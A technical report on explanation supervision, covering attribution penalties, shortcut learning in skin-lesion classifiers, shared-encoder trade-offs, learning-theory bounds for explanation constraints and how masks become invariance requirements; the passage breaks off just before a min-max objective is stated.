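# Explanation constraints as invariance requirements on the learned function

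## What is explanation supervision, and what is it meant to fix?

Explanation supervision means training a machine-learning model on human notes about which parts of an input should matter, as well as on the correct answers. A note might mark the words in a film review that carry the reviewer's opinion, or a region of a photograph that a classifier should not use. Researchers also call it machine learning from explanations, or explanation-guided learning. They mostly use it to stop a model from relying on features that give the right answers in its training data but not later.

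For example, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of skin lesions, and researchers train classifiers on them to tell cancerous lesions from benign ones. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch near the lesion, and none of the cancerous images do. A classifier can therefore get a large share of the images right from the patch alone, by labelling any lesion with a patch as benign. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 cancerous images from this collection, and later papers have used the same setup.

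In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) show that a classifier can rely on patches that appear in benign images. They trained a standard image network on the ISIC data, then cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside malignant lesions. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier flags, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same regions with synthetic skin did not produce the large drop, so the cause was the patches and not the loss of what they covered. Painting skin over the patches in benign images had a smaller effect, lowering specificity (the share of harmless lesions that the classifier clears) from 0.999 to 0.788. The network was evidently also using other information in the photographs.

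With edits of this kind, we can define a model's "reliance" on a feature as how much its prediction changes when someone changes that feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. Comparing accuracy on images with and without patches is a weaker test. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found that their ordinary classifier was right on 96.5% of the benign images with a patch and only 55.9% of those without. They suspect that the images with patches are also easier to classify for unrelated reasons, and the gap in accuracy cannot separate this effect from reliance on the patches.

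### Shortcuts, masks and core features

The patch is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Its association with the diagnosis is a spurious correlation, because benign lesions don't cause patches and a clinic could photograph a melanoma next to one.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance accuracy when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, location, number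 of white pixels), and no test on pictures from the same source can distinguish them. Collecting more data does not reliably help either, because a larger sample from the same source tends to contain the same association.

Geirhos and colleagues describe each of these rules as a relationship between input and output. This report uses the term "input-output map" for the same thing, meaning the function a model computes from inputs to predictions. Two networks can have the same input-output map even if their internal parts are quite different, but equal accuracy on the ISIC test set does not guarantee that they have the same map.

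Labels alone do not determine which function a network learns, so explanation supervision adds information, usually in the form of a mask. A mask is a list with one entry for every feature of the input (for a photograph, every pixel). An entry is 1 if an annotator has labelled the feature irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Features with a 1 are the marked features. Core features are the parts of the input that bear on the task as people understand it, here the lesion itself. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) equates "masked" with "non-core", which is convenient but not always true of real masks. For example, Nauta and colleagues note that ruler markings appear more often beside malignant lesions in the ISIC images. A ruler is not part of the lesion, so it is non-core, but the patch masks leave it unmarked.

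A program can also make the masks instead of an expert drawing them by hand. Rieger and colleagues used one that split each photograph into segments of similar colour and selected those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule suits this collection but could select the wrong segments on darker skin. When Nauta and colleagues reused the masks, they found that some did not cover the whole patch and had to enlarge them.

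### The training loss

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, written $\theta$, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Explanation supervision in its classical form adds a second term to that number. Rieger and colleagues wrote down the general version, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, still use nearly the same one:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E(f_\theta,x),\,e\big)$$

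The first term is the ordinary training loss. Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction for the input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ grows as the prediction gets worse.

In the second term, $E$ is an explanation method that takes the model and an input and usually returns an attribution, a score for each input feature that should indicate how much the feature mattered to the prediction. The human explanation, $e$, has the same format, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures the distance between the two. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts relative to wrong answers. When $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary. $E$ generally has to be differentiable because training uses gradients.

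For the skin images, $e$ is zero on the patch and unspecified elsewhere. The distance then depends only on the size of the scores on the patch, and the second term becomes an attribution penalty, which pushes the attributions of marked features towards zero.

The second term measures agreement with a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and work on explanation supervision usually measures it as agreement with a human explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the prediction. For the ordinary ISIC classifier, an attribution map with high scores on the patch is faithful but implausible to a dermatologist. After training with a penalty, the scores on the patch are low, as the dermatologist wanted. This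 may be because the classifier no longer uses the patch, or because the explanation method no longer detects a dependence that is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgements in any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. By that standard, a small $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is not evidence of faithfulness.

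### Right for the right reasons

The best-known form of the attribution penalty comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Earlier researchers had used human annotations to train support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that penalising all of a network's input gradients can improve its accuracy on new data. Ross and colleagues combined these ideas by penalising only the gradients that a mask selects.

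An input gradient is a simple kind of attribution that lists the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel. Each derivative is the change in the output divided by the change in that pixel's brightness, in the limit of tiny changes. If the derivative for a patch pixel is near zero, slightly changing that pixel alone barely affects the output.

Their full loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

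where $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features. The first sum penalises wrong answers: $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The middle sum is the new part. $A$ is the mask, so $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is marked. For each marked pixel the formula takes the rate at which the summed log-probabilities change with that pixel, squares it, and adds it to the bill. Unmarked pixels drop out, because there $A_{nd}$ is 0. The last sum is weight decay, a common device that keeps the parameters small. It is a form of smoothing: it makes the whole function vary slowly in every feature, lesion and patch alike.

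Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on the marked features instead of requiring large gradients on the core features. They did so because a good model should often have small gradients even on core features when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because human masks can be imprecise. They also considered it an advantage that the method needs no rule for altering the input, whereas testing a classifier by replacing the patch requires choosing a replacement.

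$\lambda_1$ is hard to set. The usual practice is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out photographs contain the same patches, this favours the classifier that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which took a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. With this method, their network recovered its normal accuracy on handwritten digits to which they had added a misleading grey square.

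Their case for the method is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing the explanations to match what experts know should bring the behaviour into line too. Rieger and colleagues also assume faithfulness when they ask for a "truthful explanation method". Ross and colleagues regard input gradients as necessarily faithful, while granting that they are only first-order approximations of the model. Being first-order limits how useful that faithfulness is, because the gradient at a training photograph describes the model's response to very small changes to that photograph, and pasting in a whole patch is a much larger change. Ghitu and colleagues add that in strongly non-linear networks the gradient itself can differ sharply between two inputs that look the same to a person, which makes it unreliable to train on.

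### Four things called "the explanation"

So far, "explanation" has meant a score that some method computes from the prediction function, but the term is much broader. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, note that it has no consistent definition in machine learning. They sort methods by whether human explanations serve in training as extra targets for the model to produce, as extra inputs, or as a prior, meaning information that makes some parameter settings more likely than others before the labels are taken into account. A related question is how a model's prediction depends on its own explanation.

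Input gradients and the contextual decomposition scores of Rieger and colleagues are both computed from the prediction function. Contextual decomposition splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the remainder. Once the method is fixed, the model's computation determines the score, so a penalty on the score constrains that computation. Hase and Bansal therefore class such penalties as priors. The strength of the constraint depends on which score is penalized.

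Many networks compute attention weights on the way to a prediction. These weights set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next stage. One can train them to be low on the patch, much as one trains gradients. But the prediction depends on the rest of the network as well as on these weights, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention shows what drives a prediction.

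A model can also give its explanation as a separate output. The skin classifier might have a second component, trained on dermatologists' sentences, that writes "irregular border, uneven colour" beneath each diagnosis. If the diagnosis does not depend on that sentence, the component can learn to write fluently while the classifier keeps using the patch. Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of text generator as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Hase and Bansal reviewed studies up to 2021 and found no improvement in task performance in any that used explanations as additional targets. They thought it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to produce coherent explanations without any effect on its task performance.

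A model can also produce the explanation first and compute the prediction from it. One component might crop the photograph to the lesion, or describe it in words, and a second component would diagnose from the crop or description. If the second component receives nothing else, the patch can affect the diagnosis only through what the first component outputs. A dermatologist might be unable to tell this description from the sentence beneath the diagnosis in the earlier design, but the diagnosis depends on the text only in this design.

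In all four cases, someone can train a model so that its explanations look right. Dembinsky and colleagues treat whether this changes the model's decisions as an empirical question, and in their experiments better agreement with human explanations often came without a matching change in behaviour. Heo and colleagues instead start from the observation that an ideal model must be robust to changes in the irrelevant features, and they train for that robustness directly. Their view is close to a stronger thesis, which they do not assert.

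The view of explanation constraints as invariance requirements holds that explanation supervision changes what a model relies on only if it restricts the model's input-output map, for example by requiring the same diagnosis whether or not a patch is present. If training improves the explanation without restricting that map, the classifier can keep using the patch.

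## Which explanation constraints restrict what a model can learn?

Checking this view takes a formula for reliance that works for any model, with or without an explanation attached. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for photograph $x$, for instance the probability that the lesion is malignant. Let $x'$ be a permitted altered version of $x$ that differs from it only in the marked features. The model's reliance on those features is the average size of the change:

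$$\mathrm{Rel}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\,\big|f(x')-f(x)\big|$$

If a classifier gives a melanoma a probability of 0.9, and 0.3 after someone pastes a patch beside it, that pair contributes 0.6 to the average. The result depends on the choice of photographs and replacements, but the formula uses nothing from the model except $f$, so it leaves out parameters, attention weights and generated sentences. Two networks with the same input-output map therefore have the same reliance, even if only one produces explanations that a dermatologist would accept.

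*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a similar measure based on the loss. It replaces a feature's value with the value from another, independently drawn example, and divides the expected loss after the switch by the expected loss before it. The ratio is 1 when the expected loss stays the same, which can happen even if the predictions change, because changes for better and for worse can cancel out. The average change in the prediction does not have this problem.

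Their main interest is in how much reliance can vary between models that fit the data about equally well. They collect all models whose expected loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model's loss, and report the lowest and highest reliance in that set:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f),\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{MR}$ is their ratio and $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ is the set of good models. They left computing this range for neural networks as an open problem, but a simplified version of the skin data illustrates the range. Suppose every benign photograph had a patch and no malignant one did. Then a rule that uses only the lesion and a rule that uses only the patch could both be perfectly accurate. Adding or removing a patch never changes the first rule's output and always changes the second's, so $\mathrm{Rel}(f)$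 ranges from 0 to 1 among perfect classifiers. To help, explanation supervision must lower the top end of that range.

### Two readings of the claim

The thesis that explanation supervision changes reliance only by restricting the input-output map is trivially true on one reading. Since $\mathrm{Rel}(f)$ depends only on $f$, any training that changes reliance must change $f$. This holds for every training method, including ordinary training from a different random starting point, so it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

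On the substantive reading, the thesis is that training can stop a model from using the patch only by ruling out the functions that use it, or by penalizing them more than comparable functions that do not. This could turn out to be false.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives a similar condition in a different setting, the length of a model's reasoning during training. It writes the learned function as a sum $g+h$, where $g$ is a structured part that generalises and $h$ is a shortcut, and trains the sum with a regulariser $R(g,h)$. Performance on a new distribution can improve even if the shortcut functions stay available, provided that $R$ penalises $h$ more strongly than $g$. The paper's simplest example is a regulariser that grows with the squared size of $h$.

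For explanation supervision, "cost" can be made precise in a similar way. Many parameter settings $\theta$ compute the same function, so one can group the settings by function and write the training problem as

$$\min_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f_\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\big]=\min_f\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f)+\lambda\,P(f)\big],\qquad P(f)=\min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

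$P(f)$ is the lowest explanation loss that a model can reach while still computing $f$. If $P(f)$ is the same for every $f$, the explanation term does not affect which function has the lowest total loss. The term can discourage use of the patch only if $P$ is higher for functions that use the patch than for functions that fit the labels equally well without it.

This definition does not mention the outcome of training, which keeps the substantive reading of the thesis distinct from the trivial one. If it did, a defender could respond to any drop in reliance on the patch by saying that training must have penalized that reliance somehow.

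### A separate module

Suppose that the classifier has parameters $\alpha$ and a separate text generator, with its own parameters $\beta$, writes the sentence beneath the diagnosis. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\alpha)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(e_\beta)$$

The second term does not contain $\alpha$, so the generator can reach the same lowest loss whatever function the classifier computes. $P(f)$ is therefore constant, and the best $f$ is the same for every $\lambda$. With plain gradient descent, the same starting values and the same order of examples, the classifier's parameters also follow the same path whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 1,000. Using the combined loss to decide when to stop training could make the final classifier depend on $\lambda$, but that effect would be unrelated to the sentences' content about lesions.

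In an example from Hase and Bansal, a student fits a line through the origin to some data, starting from a prior belief about the slope. A teacher can bring the student to any slope by changing the prior, or by adding a copy of one data point with a suitable new label. An additional target can therefore have the same effect as a prior. This is not an objection, because the teacher's extra point is a target for $f$ itself and so enters the task loss, while the dermatologist's sentence is a target for a different output.

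### A shared encoder

Engineers often compute both outputs from a shared encoder. The encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z$, and separate "heads" compute the diagnosis and the explanation from $z$. The explanation loss then affects the encoder's parameters, which the diagnosis also depends on, so the loss seems to have some control over $f$.

An explanation constraint may still not restrict what the model learns. Suppose the patch is always in the bottom left corner, and annotators mark that corner in every photograph. The explanation head's target is then always the same mask, which it can produce without using the encoder's output $z$. Its loss is therefore zero for any encoder and any classifier, even a classifier that uses only the patch.

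If the patch's position varies, the head needs its location, which $z$ has to carry. A large enough encoder can include the location in $z$ alongside whatever the classifier uses, so $P(f)$ is still zero for every $f$. This could even backfire, because an encoder that detects patches to mark them as irrelevant also makes them easier for the classifier to use.

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves that linear regression tasks can share an encoder without changing each other's solutions if the encoder has at least as many outputs as there are tasks. Each task has its own weights on top of the encoder, and there is a joint optimum at which every task has exactly the solution it would have had alone. A diagnosis and a one-number explanation make two tasks, so two encoder outputs are enough. A mask with many independent entries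 counts as many tasks and could need more.

With fewer outputs, the tasks have to compromise. Take two uncorrelated input features of equal variance, one for the lesion and one for the patch, and suppose the best fit to the labels is $0.6\times\text{lesion}+0.8\times\text{patch}$. The explanation task is to predict one of the two features. If the encoder has a single output, both tasks must use the same weighted combination of features, up to scale, and minimising the total squared error gives the following diagnosis weights:

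| Encoder outputs | Explanation target | $\lambda$ | Weight on lesion | Weight on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | either feature | any | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | lesion | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | lesion | very large | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | patch | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | patch | very large | 0 | 0.8 |

A narrow encoder therefore restricts $f$ and can entirely remove the patch's influence on the diagnosis, but it can just as easily remove the lesion's. A mask usually specifies where the patch is, so it is closer to the last two rows than to the middle ones.

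Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a more general limit in terms of information. If the encoder can carry at most $C$ bits about the input, then for a diagnosis $Y$ and an explanation $E$

$$I(z;Y)+I(z;E)\;\le\;C+I(Y;E)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. Say the diagnosis takes one bit, and the patch is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, which takes three. If the two are independent, an encoder with a capacity of three bits has to lose at least one bit between them. A constant mask takes zero bits and costs nothing.

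The last term in the inequality is the overlap between the tasks, since the encoder can use the same bits for both. In the ISIC photographs, this overlap is harmful because patches appear only in benign images, so detecting a patch to mark also shows that the image is benign. An encoder with limited capacity could save bits by reusing the patch for the diagnosis.

Experiments with real networks show less competition as capacity grows. In *Provenance Networks* (2025), two tasks that shared parameters interfered most in small networks, while a network with about 80 million parameters could share up to 48% of its parameters with minimal loss. This suggests that the wide encoder is the more relevant case for large models.

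It is also the harder case for the thesis. Wu and colleagues show that an optimum without any transfer exists, but gradient descent need not reach it. Gradient descent updates the encoder on both losses at once, and if several functions fit the labels equally well, a small change early in training might determine which one the model learns. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found that greater capacity brought more positive transfer between image domains and less interference, though it adds that a large model may show neither.

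The word "only" is therefore too strong. Training an explanation head can change what a classifier relies on even when $P(f)$ is zero for every function, as a side effect of how the encoder learns. But nothing in the objective ensures that this side effect reduces reliance on the patch. The evidence is not encouraging either. Hase and Bansal collected null results, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a comparison in which directly regularising attention beat a shared-encoder classifier, perhaps because the main task did not fully use what the shared parameters had learned.

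### A score computed from the prediction function

With an attribution penalty, $f$ itself determines the score, so

$$P(f)=\sum_n\big\|E(f,x_n)\odot m_n\big\|^2$$

where $m_n$ is the mask for photograph $x_n$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Functions with large scores on the patch now cost more than functions with small ones.

If $f$ is linear and the score is the input gradient, the penalty works as intended. The gradient of $w\cdot x$ is the weight vector $w$ at every input, so the penalty is zero only if all the marked weights are zero. Replacing the patch then does not change the output.

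For a neural network, the gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the training photographs, so some functions with $P(f)=0$ still rely heavily on the patch. Ghitu and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising the scores throughout a small ball around each training point, not just at the point itself. The same score then excludes more functions, but finding the worst point in a high-dimensional ball is generally intractable, so they approximate it.

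The penalty can also restrict $f$ in unintended ways. Heo and colleagues observed that it often smooths the whole model, because when the scores have no fixed scale, shrinking all of them also shrinks the marked ones.

The choice of score also matters. Dembinsky and colleagues trained models with a penalty on input gradients and examined them with six explanation methods. The improvement carried over more reliably to other gradient-based methods than to methods that perturb the input or fit a simpler model around it. This pattern would be expected if training mainly restricts the quantity in the penalty.

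A penalty on attention weights restricts the network's internals, but not necessarily $f$. If the rest of the network can compensate and still compute the same $f$, $P(f)$ is again zero.

### A prediction computed from the explanation

If a model first produces an explanation $e(x)$ and computes the diagnosis from that alone, its input-output map has the form

$$f(x)=g\big(e(x)\big)$$

Any two photographs with the same explanation must then get the same diagnosis. If replacing the patch leaves $e(x)$ unchanged, the model's reliance on the patch is exactly zero. This holds even for photographs unlike any in the training data and needs no penalty weight, because the architecture can only represent functions of $e(x)$.

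The condition most likely to fail is that the patch leaves the explanation unchanged. A component that crops the photograph might choose a different crop when there is a patch. One that writes a description might learn to write "smooth border" whenever it detects a patch, which would pass the shortcut on in medical terms. The architecture can't prevent this alone, so human supervision of $e$ has to.

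The guarantee also fails if the second component receives the original input. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes such a design, CAGE, for answering commonsense questions. It first trains one model to generate explanations from human examples, then gives those explanations to a classifier together with the question. The prediction now has the form $g(x,e(x))$. The classifier may well use the explanation, but nothing forces it to, and if it ignores the explanation it can compute any function of $x$. The same paper describes a multi-task alternative that uses one encoder for both answers and explanations, so the questions about shared capacity apply again.

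### Explanation constraints as a smaller set of functions

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) developed a learning theory for the idea that explanations help by excluding functions. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, they noted that papers on attribution penalties had reported better accuracy and robustness without analyzing why.

The framework starts from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of functions among which training can choose. An explanation is a functional $g(h,x)$ that takes a model $h$ and an input $x$ and returns a list of numbers. A set $C(x)$ of acceptable values encodes human knowledge, and a model satisfies the constraint if $g(h,x)\in C(x)$ for every $x$. For the skin images, $g$ could be the input gradient and $C(x)$ the set of gradients that are zero on the patch. The sentence from a separate text generator does not fit this definition, because the classifier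 $h$ does not determine what the generator writes.

Exact constraints are often too strict, so Pukdee and colleagues also define a loss $\phi(h,x)$ that is zero when the model satisfies the constraint at $x$ and otherwise measures the violation. The squared gradient on the marked pixels would serve, which is the penalty of Ross and colleagues again. Training may then choose only from the functions whose average violation is at most $\tau$:

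$$\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau}=\big\{h\in\mathcal{H}:\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\phi(h,x)]\le\tau\big\}$$

The benefit of a smaller class can be shown using its Rademacher complexity, $R_n$. This is the average, over many draws, of how well the best-matching function in the class fits random labels of $+1$ or $-1$ on $n$ inputs. A class that fits random labels well can also fit chance patterns in the training data, so it needs more labelled examples before its training accuracy is reliable.

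Their main theorem is about a model that minimises the training error on $n$ labelled examples, among functions whose average violation on $k$ examples with explanations is at most $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new data satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big)+2R_n\big(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

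Here $h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}$ is the best function that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. The slack $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for the error in estimating the average violation from $k$ examples, and it shrinks as $k$ grows if the constraint is learnable.

A smaller $\tau$ shrinks the class, which lowers the second term, complexity (the variance). But it may also exclude the functions that fit the data best, which raises the first term (the bias). The theorem does not assume that the human explanation is right, or that the best classifier satisfies it. A somewhat wrong constraint can still help when labels are few if it reduces variance more than it increases bias.

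A model that satisfies a constraint on the annotated photographs may or may not satisfy it on others, depending on the constraint. "Every score must lie between 0 and 1" means the same thing for any input, but the right patch mask for a new photograph depends on where the patch is. Pukdee and colleagues show that generalisation is still possible if a reasonably simple class of functions can approximate the violation $\phi(h,x)$, though it may take more annotated examples. If the constraints at different inputs were unrelated, learning some of them would give no information about the rest.

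### How many labels a constraint saves

Pukdee and colleagues work out the saving for linear models $h(x)=w\cdot x$, where the length of $w$ is at most $B$ and the inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The human explanation is a reference direction, and the constraint requires $w$ to lie within an angle $\tau$ of it. The usual complexity bound for this class is $B/\sqrt{n}$. With the constraint it becomes

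$$R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau})\;\le\;\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big(p\,\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2}\Big),\qquad p=\mathrm{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

With $d=100$ and $\tau=0.1$ radians (just under six degrees), $\sin\tau\approx0.0998$ and $p=\mathrm{erf}(0.706)\approx0.682$. The bracket is $0.068+0.159\approx0.23$, so the bound falls from $B/\sqrt n$ to about $0.23\,B/\sqrt n$. The bound scales as $1/\sqrt n$, so about 52 labelled examples now give the same bound that 1,000 gave before.

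The formula is loose for some parameter values. For $d=100$, tightening the constraint from $\tau=0.1$ to $\tau=0.01$ raises the factor from 0.23 to 0.46, even though this shrinks the allowed class and so can't increase its true complexity. The saving also depends on the data, and knowing the reference direction adds little if the inputs already lie mostly along it.

Constraining $w$ to within six degrees of a reference direction provides far more information than a mask, because it approximately fixes the relative weights of all 100 features, whereas a mask only requires some weights to be zero. Suppose an annotator marks 10 of the 100 features. Setting those weights to zero multiplies the standard bound by $\sqrt{90/100}\approx0.95$, which reduces the number of labels needed by about a tenth, and it completely removes the model's reliance on those features. The angle constraint reduces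 the number of labels needed by 95% but does not prevent the model from relying on a patch. The model can still put a weight of up to about $0.1B$ on a patch feature that has zero weight in the reference, and if the reference uses the patch, the constraint makes the model use it too.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The constraint keeps the model's input gradient within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient. The complexity is then at most $3\tau mC/\sqrt n$, compared with the standard bound of $2BC/\sqrt n$, where $B$ limits the total output weight and $C$ limits the typical size of an input. With ten units, $B=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, the bound falls from $20C/\sqrt n$ to $3C/\sqrt n$.

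The proof is easiest to follow with a single unit in each network. Each unit is active on one side of a boundary and off on the other, and its gradient is constant on each side. If the two networks have different boundaries, some inputs activate only the model's unit. At those inputs the gradients differ by the unit's whole weight, so that weight must be at most $\tau$. If the boundaries are the same, the two weights can differ by at most $\tau$. So each unit of the model either nearly matches a unit of the reference or has little effect.

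This works because the constraint holds almost everywhere, not just at the training inputs. Pukdee and colleagues ensure this by assigning infinite loss to any gradient outside the tolerance and by assuming that every region between boundaries could produce data. An ordinary attribution penalty provides neither. Pukdee and colleagues leave weaker losses for networks to future work.

One of their experiments shows how much the difference can matter. They generated data from a randomly chosen network with ten hidden units and 100 input features, and trained a second network to reproduce the first. The second network had some labelled points, 1,000 unlabelled points, and the target's exact gradient at 20 points. One method added the gradient mismatch to the loss, as in Ross and colleagues but without weight decay. The paper's own method alternates between finding a "teacher" network that stays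 close to the current model but satisfies the constraint, and training the model on the labels and the teacher's predictions for the unlabelled points.

The alternating method had the lowest error when there were few labels. Ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data without explanations, caught up when there were more. But the self-trained networks' gradients did not match the target's as well, and the simple penalty failed to enforce the constraint on new points. Measuring only the error on new data would not have revealed either problem. The alternating method also beat the others for most numbers of labels on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, where the explanations were approximate gradients of simple rules, such as checking a review for the word "delicious".

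### Fewer labels or fewer shortcuts

These results support the view that explanation constraints work by excluding functions. The measured benefit is that the model needs fewer labels to do well on data from the same source. Dropping a shortcut is a different benefit, and it can even count as a loss under the theory.

Pukdee and colleagues define the "goodness" of a constraint as the fall in complexity plus the change in the best achievable error:

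$$\big(R_n(\mathcal{H})-R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau})\big)+\big(\mathrm{err}(h^*)-\mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau)\big)$$

As the number of labels grows, the first bracket goes to zero. The second is never positive, because the best function in a smaller class cannot beat the best function in the larger one. If the best classifier of any kind is wrong on 5% of photographs from the ISIC collection, and the best one that ignores the patch is wrong on 8%, then the goodness of "ignore the patch" with unlimited labels is $-0.03$. A clinic whose photographs have no patches, or have them next to melanomas, might still much prefer the classifier that ignores the patch.

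The theorem averages every error, and the violation of the constraint, over the distribution that produced the training data. No malignant ISIC photograph contains a patch, so an average over the collection gives no weight to the melanoma photographs to which Nauta and colleagues added patches to test their classifier.

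## How does a marked feature become an invariance requirement?

Under an invariance requirement, the prediction must stay the same, or nearly so, when someone changes the marked features, even in ways that never occur in the training data, such as editing a photograph to put a patch beside a melanoma. A mask specifies where these changes may happen, but not what may replace the marked features or how much the output may change.

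The permitted altered versions of an input $x$ form its replacement set, $\mathcal R(x)$. They all agree with $x$ outside the mask $m$:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)\subseteq\{x' : (1-m)\odot x'=(1-m)\odot x\}$$

For a skin photograph, the set might contain the same lesion with a patch of every other colour, or with skin painted over the patch. The requirement also needs a tolerance $\eta$, the largest acceptable change in the output. This tolerance can apply to every member of the set or only to the average:

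$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal R(x)}|f(x')-f(x)|\le\eta\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb E_{x'\in\mathcal R(x)}|f(x')-f(x)|\le\eta$$

The average version limits reliance as defined earlier, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose that one patch colour in a hundred lowers a melanoma's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and the other 99 have no effect. The average change is 0.008, which most people would accept, but the largest is 0.8. A clinic that uses the one bad colour would miss the cancer. The worst-case version rules this out, but it requires finding the worst replacement.

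A replacement set can also be too small. Suppose a classifier answers "benign" whenever it detects a patch, and otherwise diagnoses the lesion correctly. It is right about every ISIC photograph. Removing or recolouring the patch in a benign photograph does not change its answer, because the lesion itself is benign. The patch masks are empty for malignant photographs, so each melanoma's replacement set contains only the original. The classifier therefore meets the requirement exactly, but it misses any melanoma with a patch beside it. To exclude this classifier, the replacement sets for melanomas must include images with pasted patches, like those in the test by Nauta and colleagues.

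A mask cannot isolate some shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted items of clothing onto photographs and, in one version of the dataset, tinted the whole image in a colour linked to the type of garment. The tint covers the garment as well, so replacing the background leaves part of the shortcut in place. One could still require the same answer for every tint, but the altered images would differ from the original in core pixels too.

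### Keeping the label or keeping the output

A constant function trivially satisfies a requirement to keep the output unchanged. For example, a classifier that gives every photograph a 10% probability of malignancy meets it with $\eta=0$. Training therefore has to combine this requirement with the ordinary task loss, which penalises the constant function for ignoring the lesion.

The alternative is to require the correct label on every altered version by keeping $\ell(f(x'),y)$ small, where $\ell$ is the task loss for one example. The constant function fails this requirement because its prediction of 10% is poor for a melanoma.

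Keeping the label also limits how much the output can change. If $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and is at most $\phi$ on both the original and the altered photograph, the model assigns the correct class a probability of at least $e^{-\phi}$ on both. The two probabilities can then differ by at most $1-e^{-\phi}$, which is about 0.05 for $\phi=0.05$.

This bound is useful only if the model can be confident. Some lesions are ambiguous even to an expert, and the model might give one a probability of 0.6 with a patch and 0.8 without. Both probabilities are on the same side of 0.5, but neither loss is small enough for the bound to be informative. Under a requirement on the output, the two probabilities must still match. This requirement also needs no labels, so it can be applied to undiagnosed photographs.

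### The min-max objective and three ways to approximate it

Heo and colleagues chose to keep the label in the worst case. Their objective is

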